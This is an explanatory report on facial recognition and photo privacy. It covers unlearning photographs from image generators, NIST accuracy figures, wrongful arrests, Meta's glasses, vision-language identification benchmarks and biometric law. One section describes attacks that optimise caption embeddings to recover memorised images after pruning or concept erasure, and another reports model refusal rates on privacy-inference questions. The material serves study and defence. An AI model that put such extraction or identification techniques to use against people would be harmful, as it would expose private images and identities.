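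The public register of data brokers may be more useful to a Californian worried about photographs, who can use its entries to decide which companies to contact directly. Brokers must declare whether they collected biometric data in the past year and whether they supplied data to developers of generative AI. A false entry costs the broker $200 for each day it remains, even if it was an honest mistake, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

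### When deletion requires a picture of the face

Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police forces, was on California's data broker register by July 2020, according to the state Attorney General's *Data Broker Registration for Clearview AI, Inc* (2020). On its deletion form, the company tells people that it cannot search by name and needs a picture of them, which it will delete after processing the request. A name and phone number sent through DROP would therefore do little to help Clearview find someone in its index.

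Clearview's executives had said that the company blocks any later collection of pictures of Californians who opt out. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog saw a contradiction in this and asked how Clearview could recognise those people in new pictures after deleting the ones they had sent.

A company may delete a person's photograph but keep a face template made from it, so that it can recognise and exclude new photographs of her. This means it still holds data about her face after she has asked for it to be deleted. If the company deletes the template as well, its next crawl may add her again. The company should tell her about both outcomes and let her choose. Clearview's settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union gave Illinois residents the first kind of protection. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* describes a form through which they upload a photograph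 to have their faceprints blocked from search results.

Blocking also becomes less accurate as more people ask for it. Suppose a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, and 100,000 people are on the block list. If the errors are independent, a new picture of someone who is not on the list has a 9.5% chance of matching somebody who is:

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

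A face-search company would lose nearly a tenth of its other pictures this way, so it has a commercial reason to raise the matching threshold. A higher threshold would miss more pictures of the people who had opted out.

Making a request can also expose personal information. PimEyes, a face-search website open to the public, asks anyone who wants to opt out for a photograph of their face and an identity document. In a consumer alert, the Cook County State's Attorney's Office (2024), the prosecutor for the Chicago area, advised people to hide their name on the document and choose a photograph with no other identifying information in the background.

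A developer removing one known photograph from a training set can avoid most of this. It can search for the photograph's web address, then its caption. If the woman supplies the picture, the developer can also compute a perceptual hash, a short code that stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses an image, and use it to find copies at other addresses. The developer needs a face template only if she asks it to find every photograph of her, including those she has never seen.

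### Retraining a model without the photograph

Companies often respond to deletion requests about a trained model by restricting its output. OpenAI lets people ask it to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic says it does not link personal data in its training material to individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data, but it considers complaints about particular answers from its model, Claude. An output filter may leave the information in the model's weights.

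Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. The surest method is to delete the photograph and all its near-duplicates and train again from the beginning, but doing this for each request is far too expensive with a large generator. A developer can more realistically collect requests and leave those pictures out of the training data for its next model. Waiting for the next model is hard to reconcile with the duty to erase data without undue delay if the current one can reproduce the photograph. Regulators have sometimes gone further and made companies delete whole models.

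A developer that plans ahead can reduce the computation needed for retraining. In a design called SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, the developer splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. To delete a photograph, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 100 equal parts, one deletion requires about 1% of the original computation.

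The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If $k$ people ask for the deletion of one randomly placed picture each, the expected number of parts to retrain is

$$100\left(1-0.99^{k}\right)$$

Ten requests affect about 10 parts, and 100 requests affect about 63. Near-duplicates of a picture may also be in different parts. Each model learns from fewer pictures, which can lower its quality, and experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues suggest that models memorise earlier when their training sets are smaller. Stability AI did not build Stable Diffusion this way, so the method cannot help people whose pictures were already used to train it.

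### Erasing a name and pruning weights

In 2022 Ars Technica asked Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, whether the company could "un-train" Stable Diffusion on particular pictures. He said fine-tuning could already do something similar, but gave no plan for doing it at the request of people like Lapine.

Several methods, known as concept erasure, fine-tune a model so that it no longer draws what a word or phrase refers to. In ESD, the developer trains the model to shift its noise prediction in the opposite direction to the one the phrase used to cause. In Concept Ablation, the developer trains the model to treat a specific phrase like a more general one, so that a woman's name produces the same range of pictures as "a woman".

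Concept erasure suits a well-known person who wants a generator to stop drawing her by name, though it also affects everyone else with that name. It does little for the woman at Whitby, because her name is not in the caption. Erasing "Whitby harbour" would stop the model from drawing the harbour for anyone.

Pruning targets individual photographs. The developer runs the model with a caption known to reproduce a picture, identifies the weights that seem responsible, and sets them to zero. One method, NeMo, selects neurons in the attention layers that are unusually active for the memorised caption. Another, Wanda, scores each weight in a different set of layers by multiplying its size by the activity passing through it, and removes about 1% of the weights in those layers. Both methods take much less computation than retraining and leave most of the model unchanged.

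### How pruned photographs came back

*Finding DoRI* tested whether pruning removes a photograph or only stops its caption from retrieving it. The study used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 500 captions known to trigger memorised images, concentrating on copies of whole images. It generated ten pictures for each caption and counted an image as still memorised if at least one scored above 0.7 for similarity on SSCD, the copy-detection network.

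Before pruning, the model reproduced 98% of the memorised images when given their captions. Pruning with NeMo reduced this to 20%, and pruning with Wanda reduced it to zero. Without changing the pruned model, the researchers then adjusted each caption's embedding to make the memorised image easier to reconstruct. With these altered embeddings, the model reproduced 99% of the images after NeMo and 72% after Wanda.

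The search uses the photograph itself, so it might have forced the model to draw a picture it had never stored. To check this, the researchers ran the same 50 adjustments on images the model had not memorised. At most 2% of these came back as copies, and reliably producing an arbitrary picture took more than 500 adjustments. Most of the pruned images must therefore still have been in the model in some form.

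This test shows that the developer could not honestly claim to have erased the photograph. It does not show how easily a stranger could find an unknown picture, because an attacker needs the photograph to run the search. For one memorised image, 100 random starting embeddings all led to the photograph after adjustment. The model's internal activity differed about as much between these embeddings as between captions for different memorised images, which helps to explain why removing a few weights fails to erase the photograph.

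The images were still recoverable after repeated rounds of pruning with NeMo. Heavier pruning with Wanda, which removed 10% of the weights, erased the images but substantially damaged the model's ability to make other pictures.

### Erasing a photograph by fine-tuning

The same researchers propose a method that adjusts every weight in the model. The developer must already know which images the model has memorised, and then proceeds as follows:

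1. **Make substitutes.** The developer temporarily prunes the model and gives it the memorised caption. The resulting pictures have similar content to the photograph but are not copies.
2. **Find ways back.** A program searches for altered embeddings that still make the model reproduce the photograph.
3. **Redirect them.** The developer trains the model to produce the substitutes when it receives those embeddings.
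4. **Protect everything else.** During the same training, the model also practises on ordinary captioned pictures, so that it does not lose its general ability.
5. **Search again.** Each change to the model may leave other ways back, so the program keeps looking for new embeddings as training continues.

The training loss adds the ordinary loss $L$ to a second term:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t,t,y_{\text{adv}})\|^2\right]$$

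Here $\tilde{x}_t$ is a substitute picture with noise added, and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is an altered embedding that previously made the model generate the photograph. The second term is small when the model treats the substitute as the right picture for that embedding.

After five passes through the training material, the researchers attacked the model again and compared it with models treated by other methods:

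| Method | Memorised images recovered with altered embeddings |
|---|---|
| ESD (concept erasure) | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 97% |
| NeMo (pruning) | 99% |
| Wanda (pruning) | 72% |
| SISS (fine-tuning to remove single images) | 39% |
| The researchers' fine-tuning | 2% |

The new method did not harm picture quality, and the FID score improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, it reduced recovery to 6%, compared with 100% after NeMo and 53% after Wanda. The comparison is a little unfair to ESD and Concept Ablation, which are meant to remove broad subjects rather than single photographs. Their poor results still matter to anyone who is offered concept erasure in response to a deletion request.

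The researchers measured the 2% figure with the same kind of search they used during training, so another attack might recover more. The choice of attack made a large difference in their study. UnlearnDiffAtk, an established attack on concept erasure, failed to bring back images after pruning, so a developer who used only that test would have wrongly concluded that pruning worked. A convincing test needs several attacks, including at least one the developer did not use while repairing the model.

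The method may also remove the model's copy of a photograph but leave it able to produce the person's likeness. If the photograph is a portrait, the substitute images may resemble her too, so the developer would have to run a separate face comparison on the repaired model's pictures. The developer would also have to keep the photograph until the work was finished, because it is needed to search for any remaining ways to make the model reproduce it.

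Repairing the original model does not repair models already derived from it, such as RealisticVision 5.1. The developer can withdraw the old weights and ask people to switch to the repaired version, but cannot force them to.

### An honest reply

Suppose the woman writes to the Berlin developer on 8 December 2026. She attaches the picture, gives the blog's address, and asks the developer to delete the photograph from its files and from its image generator, whose weights anyone can download. The developer has until 8 January 2027 to respond.

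It finds one row with that address and uses a perceptual hash to find two more copies on other websites. It then generates 500 pictures from the original caption and 500 from variations of it, compares them with the photograph and with her face, and finds no matches. Finding no copy in 500 attempts with the original caption suggests that the model would produce one from that caption less than about 0.6% of the time.

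If the test had produced a copy, the developer should have withdrawn the model, repaired it by fine-tuning, and attacked it in several ways before releasing it again. As it is, the developer could write:

> We found three copies of your photograph in our training data and have deleted them and their captions. Our backups will expire by 31 January. We have kept the three web addresses and a short code computed from the picture so that we can avoid downloading it again. The code does not identify your face, and it may miss a heavily cropped copy. We trained our current image generator on your photograph and have not removed its influence from that model. We tried to make the model reproduce the picture, using the original caption and variations of it, and did not succeed, but somebody using another method might. We will leave the picture out of the next model we train. Other people have downloaded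 our current model, and we cannot change their copies. We found the picture's address in a table published by LAION. If you agree, we will forward your request to LAION, but other developers may also have the picture and we do not know who they all are. We have not looked for other photographs of you because we would have to make a template of your face to do so. You can ask us to do this. If you disagree with our decision not to retrain the current model, you can complain to the Berlin data protection commissioner or go to court.

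## Identifying people in photographs of public places

Somebody could try to identify the woman photographed at Whitby without an image generator, either by searching for her face among other photographs or by asking a vision-language model to work from the clues around her.

### From a face to a list of candidates

A face search takes six steps:

1. **Detect.** The program finds the woman's face in the picture.
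2. **Align.** It rotates and crops the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.
3. **Make a template.** A network turns the aligned face into an embedding.
4. **Search.** The program compares this template with those in a gallery, the database of faces that the system already holds.
5. **Rank.** It sorts the gallery faces by similarity score.
6. **Apply a threshold.** It discards every candidate that scores below a chosen level.

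The result is a name only if somebody stored a name with the gallery picture or if the page it came from gives one.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, runs the main public tests of face search. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who presents NIST's results, distinguishes two ways of using the ranked list. An automatic system, such as a boarding gate, sets a high threshold and acts on whatever passes it. An investigator sets the threshold to zero and looks through the top few candidates, perhaps eight, so the list always contains somebody, even if the person in the photograph is not in the gallery.

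NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance of a correct match. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others use one from 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a score often changes with a new version of the same software.

### The two error rates

A search can miss a person who is in the gallery, or it can return a stranger. NIST measures each error separately:

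- **The miss rate** (false negative identification rate) is the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person does not appear at or above the threshold.
- **The false alarm rate** (false positive identification rate) is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled in which anybody appears at or above the threshold.

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at which it was measured. In an older round of NIST's tests, software from the French company IDEMIA missed 0.16% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million police mugshots and 0.35% in an equally large gallery of visa and border photographs, according to ID Tech Wire. NIST had set the threshold so that at most 0.3% of searches for absent people raised a false alarm.

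Later rounds used larger galleries. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that IDEMIA's software was right 99.88% of the time in the mugshot test with 12 million people. In July 2024 NEC had a miss rate of 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's current search tests and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rates, but the claimed gains fit a long trend of improvement.

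These results depend on good photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and reports worse accuracy on webcam pictures and "wild" images taken without such controls. Even in its 2019 tests, NIST found that for at least 5% of images the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to judge them.

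Grother now argues that face search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the gallery picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has only limited quality problems. He lists twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks as exceptions. The exception for twins matters because about 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin.

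To show how much face recognition software has improved, Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for himself with ten current programs. Searches using photographs from 2003 to 2021 returned the portrait as the top match with a high score, including one photograph in full profile and others with his head tilted by 40 or 55 degrees. Most or all of the programs still failed on a few harder pictures. The demonstration used only one man's face, but it means that turning away from the camera no longer gives reliable protection.

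Facial recognition software can miss a match when a face is tiny or blurred, but Grother shows that it can also produce false matches. When he reduced a face to 32 by 24 pixels, the software gave it a high similarity score with somebody else's. A distant bystander in a street scene may therefore be both harder to identify and more likely to be mistaken for someone else.

### Differences between groups

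*Face Technology Evaluations* reports that in NIST's 2019 tests of nearly 200 programs on more than 18 million pictures, the accuracy of most programs varied with age, sex and race. Misses and false matches vary for different reasons. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, misses depend heavily on photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall and very short people at an angle. False matches differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, which can happen if a group was under-represented in the training data.

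Grother reports that, at a fixed threshold, one program wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 when both came from the same part of Eastern Europe, and about one in 1,550 when both came from the same part of West Africa. If a shop used that threshold with a watchlist of 1,000 young men from a customer's own region, an innocent Eastern European customer would have about a 4% chance of matching someone on the list, and an innocent West African about a 48% chance. A sensible shop would choose a stricter threshold, but it would apply the same one to everybody, so a gap would probably remain.

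The makeup of the gallery being searched also affects false alarm rates. One program in NIST's 2025 explanation raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, so an East Asian woman had far more people to be confused with. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, dividing each group's false alarm rate by its number of women in the gallery gives a rate about 60 times the Eastern European one for East Asian women and about 50 times for West African women. On that rough calculation, the program was almost equally bad at telling apart East Asian women and telling apart West African women, which the published false alarm rates don't show.

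How much false alarm rates differ between groups depends greatly on the program. For another program in the same explanation, no group of women had a false alarm rate more than three times that of Eastern European women. *The Critics Were Wrong*, published in 2020 by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, similarly replied to critics of the 2019 study that some of the most accurate programs had "undetectable" differences in false alarms. That is a fair reply to the claim that all face search is equally biased, but it does not help people whose local police force bought a program with larger differences.

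### What a match means for a police lead

Suppose a police force has a picture of a thief and a gallery of ten million people, and its software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, the false-match rate Apple claims for Face ID. Each search will return about ten strangers on average, and the chance that it returns none is about one in 22,000. If the thief is in the gallery in half of the searches and the software always finds him when he is, 100 searches will produce 50 correct candidates and about 1,000 innocent ones. A candidate chosen at random would then have a one-in-21 chance of being the thief.

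The best programs do much better than this with good photographs. A false alarm rate of 0.3% in a gallery of 1.6 million implies about two false matches per billion comparisons. At that rate, 100 searches of ten million faces would produce about two innocent candidates alongside the 50 correct ones. But if the thief were in the gallery in only one of the 100 searches, they would produce about two innocent candidates and one correct one. The value of a match therefore depends on how likely the gallery was to contain the culprit, which the police usually do not know.

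This assumes that a search consists of separate comparisons, each with the same chance of error. NIST cautions that some programs do not work that way, so a buyer has to measure their false alarms in actual searches. Programs will also match a grainy still from a security camera less accurately than a mugshot.

When investigators search without a threshold, the number of false positives matters less than how they use the list of candidates. Security Magazine quotes Grother as explaining in 2019 that a false positive in such a search "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates that warrant further scrutiny". Proper scrutiny protects an innocent person, but the software has picked the candidates from millions because they look like the culprit, so an officer comparing the two faces or a witness viewing a line-up is likely to see the same resemblance. Evidence that does not depend on the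 face, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or an alibi, is a much better check.

### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. State police had used facial recognition to compare a still from the shop's security video with a gallery that included his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, then picked him out of a photo line-up. The police held Williams for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people solely because of a facial recognition search or a photo line-up that directly follows one.

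Other cases show the same weakness. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and after the victim picked her from a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not described a pregnant woman. In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in 2019 over a hotel theft that happened while he was about 30 miles away. In 2022, police in Georgia held Randal Quran Reid for nearly a week because investigators in Louisiana had matched him to a thief who used stolen credit cards. Reid said he had never been to Louisiana.

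In January 2025, *The Washington Post* counted at least eight such arrests in the United States and reported that police had often skipped basic checks, such as asking about an alibi. Most of the people arrested were Black. That pattern is consistent with NIST's findings on false matches, but eight cases are too few to tell how much of it comes from the software's errors and how much from differences in whom the police search for and arrest.

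Supporters of the technology point out that eight wrongful arrests is a small number compared with the many searches that police run. But eight is a minimum, because officers do not always tell defendants that a face search led to them, and someone who accepts a plea bargain may never find out. Nobody can calculate how often a police search leads to a wrongful arrest without a record of all searches and their results.

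### Clearview, PimEyes and phone apps

Clearview AI built its gallery by copying photographs from social media, news sites and other public pages. By 2024 the company claimed to hold more than 50 billion pictures. A police officer uploads a photograph and receives similar faces with links to the pages they came from, which may show a person's name, workplace or friends. Clearview sells mainly to police and other government agencies, partly because of the legal proceedings against it. Unlike a police mugshot collection, its gallery consists mostly of people who have never had dealings with the police.

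PimEyes offers a similar service to anyone who pays for a subscription. It searches pictures on open web pages and says it leaves out social media. Its rules allow customers to search only for their own faces, but *The New York Times* found in 2022 that nothing stopped them from searching for other people. PimEyes may be the greater risk for the woman at Whitby, because few police officers have a reason to look for her, whereas a former partner or an infatuated stranger might. The blog photograph is also the kind of picture PimEyes collects.

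Face search is now also used on the street. Since 2025, American immigration officers have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people they stop and search for them in government databases. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to a face search site and a language model, and showed that this could find the names and other details of strangers on public transport. They did not release their program, which linked products that people could already buy and required no new recognition technology.

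A bystander who sees a phone pointed at them has a chance to object. Meta's glasses have a small light that comes on during recording, but *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that people have physically disabled it to film covertly.

### NameTag

On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses to Millions* reported that Meta had put an unreleased face-recognition system into the phone app for its smart glasses. More than 50 million phones had the app. Meta called the system NameTag internally and had not switched it on.

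According to Horne, one model on the phone would have detected faces, a second would have cropped them, and a third would have turned them into templates to compare with others stored on the phone. The app would then have alerted the wearer to a match. Meta had added the main components as early as January, while publicly saying it was still "thinking through" face recognition. By May Meta had named the feature "Connections" in the app, with text inviting users to "remember the people you met". In February, *The New York Times* had reported on internal documents about the plan, including a suggestion that a "dynamic political environment" would keep likely critics busy with other matters.

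Meta replied that the code was "merely evidence" of exploration, that nothing had shipped to consumers, and that it was not building a central database of faces. Andy Stone, a Meta vice president, called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Meta had not shipped a working feature, but it had shipped the code. WIRED found that the next day's version of the app no longer contained the face recognition libraries. Meta denied that the timing was related to the report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

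*Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), published in September on the blog SmarterArticles, reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had campaigned against NameTag, had declared a partial victory. By early December, Meta did not appear to have launched the feature or promised never to launch it.

A system limited to the wearer's own contacts would be much less dangerous than PimEyes, and more accurate. With 500 stored faces and a false match rate of one in a million, a wearer who looked at 200 strangers a day would see a wrong name about once every ten days. But the app must make a template of a passer-by's face to check whether they are a contact, and Constantin reports that NameTag also stored unrecognised faces on the phone. Everyone who glanced at the woman at Whitby through such glasses would then have a template of her face on their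 phone, and a later update could put a name to it.

### Identification without matching the face

A vision-language model can identify somebody from clues such as a name badge or a uniform, even if the face is blurred or face templates are banned. Models can also name a well-known person from their face because the training data contained many captioned pictures of them, but this is unlikely to work for someone who appears in a single holiday photograph that doesn't name them.

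Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPriv*, tested whether models can connect separate pieces of information about one person. To avoid exposing real people, they invented 40 people and gave each a written profile and ten pictures, such as a face, a document or a travel record. The full benchmark has 1,119 images and 7,414 questions in English and Chinese, and covers 36 kinds of private information, from health to home address.

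Four of its nine tasks ask what a model can see, for instance whether it can read a card number or mark where it appears. The other five ask what it can infer. A model may have to decide whether two pictures show the same person, match a known detail to the right individual, or work through a chain from a face to a place to an identity. The researchers tested more than 50 models and counted both refusals and wrong answers as failures. They then calculated accuracy again for only the questions that each model answered:

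| Model | Accuracy on all inference questions | Accuracy when it answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 scores about half as high as Qwen3-VL in the first column because it refuses more often. Sun and colleagues conclude that safety training hides the ability without removing it. The last two rows may overstate that ability somewhat, because the models might have refused the harder questions.

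The refusals were also erratic. GPT-5 refused 43% of the English questions and 56% of the Chinese ones. Its refusal rate rose from 30% at the lowest reasoning setting to 68% at the highest. A prompt asking for structured reasoning raised its accuracy slightly, from 52% to 57%.

The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 87.1%, almost the same as the 32-billion-parameter version, so smaller model size offered little protection. The smaller version can run on an ordinary computer, where no company can monitor its use or block a request.

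MultiPriv tests a narrower task than finding a stranger's name, because the researchers supplied all the pieces of information and made sure they fitted together. A real searcher would have to collect them from a much larger and messier set. Some tasks also include faces, so the scores do not measure how much a model could achieve from context alone. The researchers did not test models that can search the web or query outside databases. Those tools could make identification considerably easier, since the model could look for missing pieces itself.

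### Finding where a photograph was taken

The place in a photograph can reveal a person's home, school or daily routine, and it narrows the search for their name. In an early version of *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photographs, and it placed 60% of them within a mile of the true location. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. Street layouts and front gardens were among the most useful clues, and hiding such clues made the model's guesses worse.

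The later version tested 11 models on 500 photographs, including selfies taken in private settings. Most of the models located the pictures better than untrained people did. Models make this skill available to anyone with a picture. Geolocation experts already had it, but they work slowly and few stalkers have access to one.

Removing the location tags from a photograph is therefore no longer enough to hide where it was taken. A model would add little to the Whitby picture, because the caption already names the harbour. Its ability to infer the location would matter more for a selfie the woman took at her own front door.

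### What developers allow their models to do

The leading developers have published rules on naming people, but they cover different things. When OpenAI introduced image input in 2023, it reported training the model, GPT-4V, to refuse to identify people from photographs. In the company's own tests, the model refused more than 98% of such requests and never gave a correct name. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also ban customers from building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.

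According to Anthropic's documentation, its model Claude cannot be used to name people in images and will refuse to do so. In the instructions it published for its 2024 models, the company went further and told Claude to respond as if it could not recognise any face, even a famous one. Users could still say who was in the picture and ask questions on that assumption.

Google and Meta have put more of the responsibility on users. Google's prohibited use policy forbids tracking people without their consent and using biometrics without legally required consent. The terms for Meta's downloadable Llama models forbid inferring private information about someone's identity without a legal right to do so. Such terms give the companies grounds to close an account or withdraw a licence, but they do not stop a model from answering a prohibited request.

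MultiPriv partly tests how these rules work in practice. Llama 4 refused essentially none of the inference questions, despite the terms attached to it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81%, so it refused at most about a fifth of them. Neither result proves that a model broke its developer's rules, because the people were invented and the researchers supplied identifying details. The results do suggest that a rule against naming faces leaves much of the problem unsolved, because a model can follow it and still connect a badge in one picture to an address in another.

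A better rule would depend on what the user is trying to learn. Reading a speaker's name from a conference badge is usually harmless, but working out where a woman in a street photograph lives rarely is. Models cannot reliably identify a user's purpose, so this rule would sometimes block a worried relative and sometimes help a stalker who gives a plausible story.

### The case for identification and the case against it

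Blind people have one of the strongest claims to the technology, because sighted people can already recognise colleagues across a room without asking permission. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand, had been using an early version of OpenAI's image model when the app began to hide faces from him. He told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he wanted the same access to information as a sighted person. A tool that recognised only people who had agreed to it would meet part of this need, but it would not identify a famous actor who had not agreed.

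Face search can also find missing people. Delhi police reported in 2018 that a four-day trial had matched almost 3,000 missing children with children living in care homes. But later that year the police told a court that the system's accuracy was only 2%, so the trial result alone was a poor guide to how well the system worked. Grother lists children, along with ageing, injury and very poor pictures, among the main remaining causes of error.

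Searching for duplicates is useful against fraud. NIST gives the example of someone who is refused a visa and applies again under another name. Conditions here are favourable for facial recognition because officials control the photography and can check a match against documents before acting on it.

A face search can give police a lead when they have only a picture, such as one of an abused child they need to find. It can also help defendants. In Florida, Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide because police believed he had been driving the car in a crash that killed his friend. In 2022 his lawyers used Clearview to identify a passer-by from police video. The man confirmed that he had pulled Conlyn from the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge.

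Identifying people in photographs of public places can endanger those who have good reason not to be found. A woman who has left a violent partner can change her name and phone number but not her face. If a friend posts a picture of her at a street market, a public face search service may lead the former partner to her new town. Greater accuracy makes wrongful arrests less likely but makes this harm worse. Critics who object only to errors and bias will have few objections left once errors are rare.

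The other main objection is that face recognition may deter people from protesting. In 2020 New York police used it while looking for Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser whom they accused of shouting into an officer's ear through a megaphone, and dozens of officers then surrounded his home. In Moscow, police used camera footage to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro in 2019 with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. People who know that everyone in a crowd can be identified from camera footage may stay at home. Researchers can hardly count the people who stay away, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but it affects people who have done nothing wrong and have never been misidentified.

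Most of the benefits do not require a gallery of everybody. A blind user's contacts, a register of missing children and a file of visa applicants are limited collections with a defined purpose, and a smaller gallery also produces fewer false matches. Conlyn's case is the awkward exception, because his lawyers needed to find a man who had no reason to be on any list. An open index such as PimEyes can also find such people for a stalker, and the person in the photograph cannot tell whether a lawyer or a stalker is searching.

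## The rules on facial recognition

Anyone who builds or uses a face search needs to know whether the law lets them collect faces, turn them into templates and search for people in public places, and who checks that they comply. The answers differ so much between jurisdictions that the same product can be legal in London, prohibited in Berlin and open to lawsuits in Chicago.

### Collecting faces

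The European Union has the strictest rule on collection. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that create or enlarge a face recognition database through "untargeted scraping" of the internet or security camera footage. The ban covers selling such a system as well as using one. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the ban, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

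Scraping is untargeted when the collector gathers faces indiscriminately, so a detective who collects pictures of one named fugitive does not break this ban. The ban also applies only if the database is meant for recognising people. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission excludes systems that collect faces to train a generator of fictitious people. The developer in Berlin who trains on LAION's pictures therefore has to consider the GDPR but not this ban.

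Data protection authorities had already fined Clearview under the GDPR between 2022 and 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Under the AI Act, a company can no longer defend untargeted scraping by arguing that its interests outweigh those of the people pictured. The ban covers systems that create or expand a database, so it might not apply to a customer who searches an index completed before February 2025, though the GDPR still would.

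Britain has no equivalent ban and relies on its general data protection law. The best-known biometric law in the United States, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier. A company can copy photographs of Illinois residents without breaking that law, but it must comply once it scans the geometry of their faces.

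Texas deals with online photographs more directly. Under its biometric law, since January 2026, a picture being online does not count as consent to capture the face in it, unless the person pictured made it public. This rule would protect the woman at Whitby, whose picture somebody else posted, but not a person who posts selfies. The same amendment exempts the training of AI systems that nobody uses to identify particular people.

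China's Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, in force since 1 June 2025, similarly exempt research on facial recognition and the training of its algorithms, though the country's general privacy law still applies to both. Under the measures, an organisation may install facial recognition equipment in a public place only if public security requires it, and must put up a prominent sign. Nobody may install it inside hotel rooms, public toilets, bathhouses or changing rooms.

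### Making a template

In the EU, a business that turns faces into templates to identify people needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, because a legitimate interest alone is not enough. The exceptions most likely to matter are the person's explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in EU or national law.

A gym can rely on consent if members choose freely between showing their face and showing a card. A shop looking for known thieves cannot, because it has to make a template of every customer's face, and a sign on the door does not produce explicit consent. Deleting the unmatched templates a second later reduces the harm, but the shop has still processed them, so it needs a national law that permits the practice. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has such a provision, a condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, and some retailers rely on it.

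European police forces follow a separate directive, which allows them to process biometric data only where "strictly necessary". The EU's Court of Justice applied that standard to the French police's practice of taking suspects' fingerprints and photographs. According to EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling*, police can therefore never collect such data systematically, and must show that no less intrusive method would work.

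BIPA requires a private organisation to tell people in writing that it is collecting their face geometry, why, and for how long, and to obtain a written release. It must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data. Anyone whose rights it violates can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for their actual losses if these are greater.

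In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan was a separate violation. A worker whose face was scanned four times a day for 250 days could therefore, in theory, claim $1 million for 1,000 negligent violations. The legislature amended the law in August 2024, and a person can now recover only once when the same organisation repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method, which reduces the worker's claim for collection to $1,000. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release.

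The amendment reduces liability much less for a company that scans many different people once each. Making face templates of 100,000 Illinois residents without permission could still cost $100 million, so BIPA remains a serious threat to anyone building a face index. BIPA does not apply to state or local government, their contractors or many financial institutions.

Texas requires a business to inform people and get their consent before capturing their biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose. The consent does not have to be in writing, and only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

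Washington State's 2017 biometric law looks similar, but it excludes photographs, videos and "data generated therefrom", which appears to leave out most face templates. The state's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses in March 2024, partly fills this gap. Despite its name, it covers biometric data in general, including face images from which software can extract a template. It requires consent for most uses and lets individuals sue.

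Under China's measures, an organisation that relies on consent must obtain it separately from any general terms and let people withdraw it. If another method would serve the same purpose, the organisation cannot make face recognition the only way to prove identity. That rule would help a resident whose housing block has replaced its keys with a face scanner. By default, face data must stay on the device that collected it.

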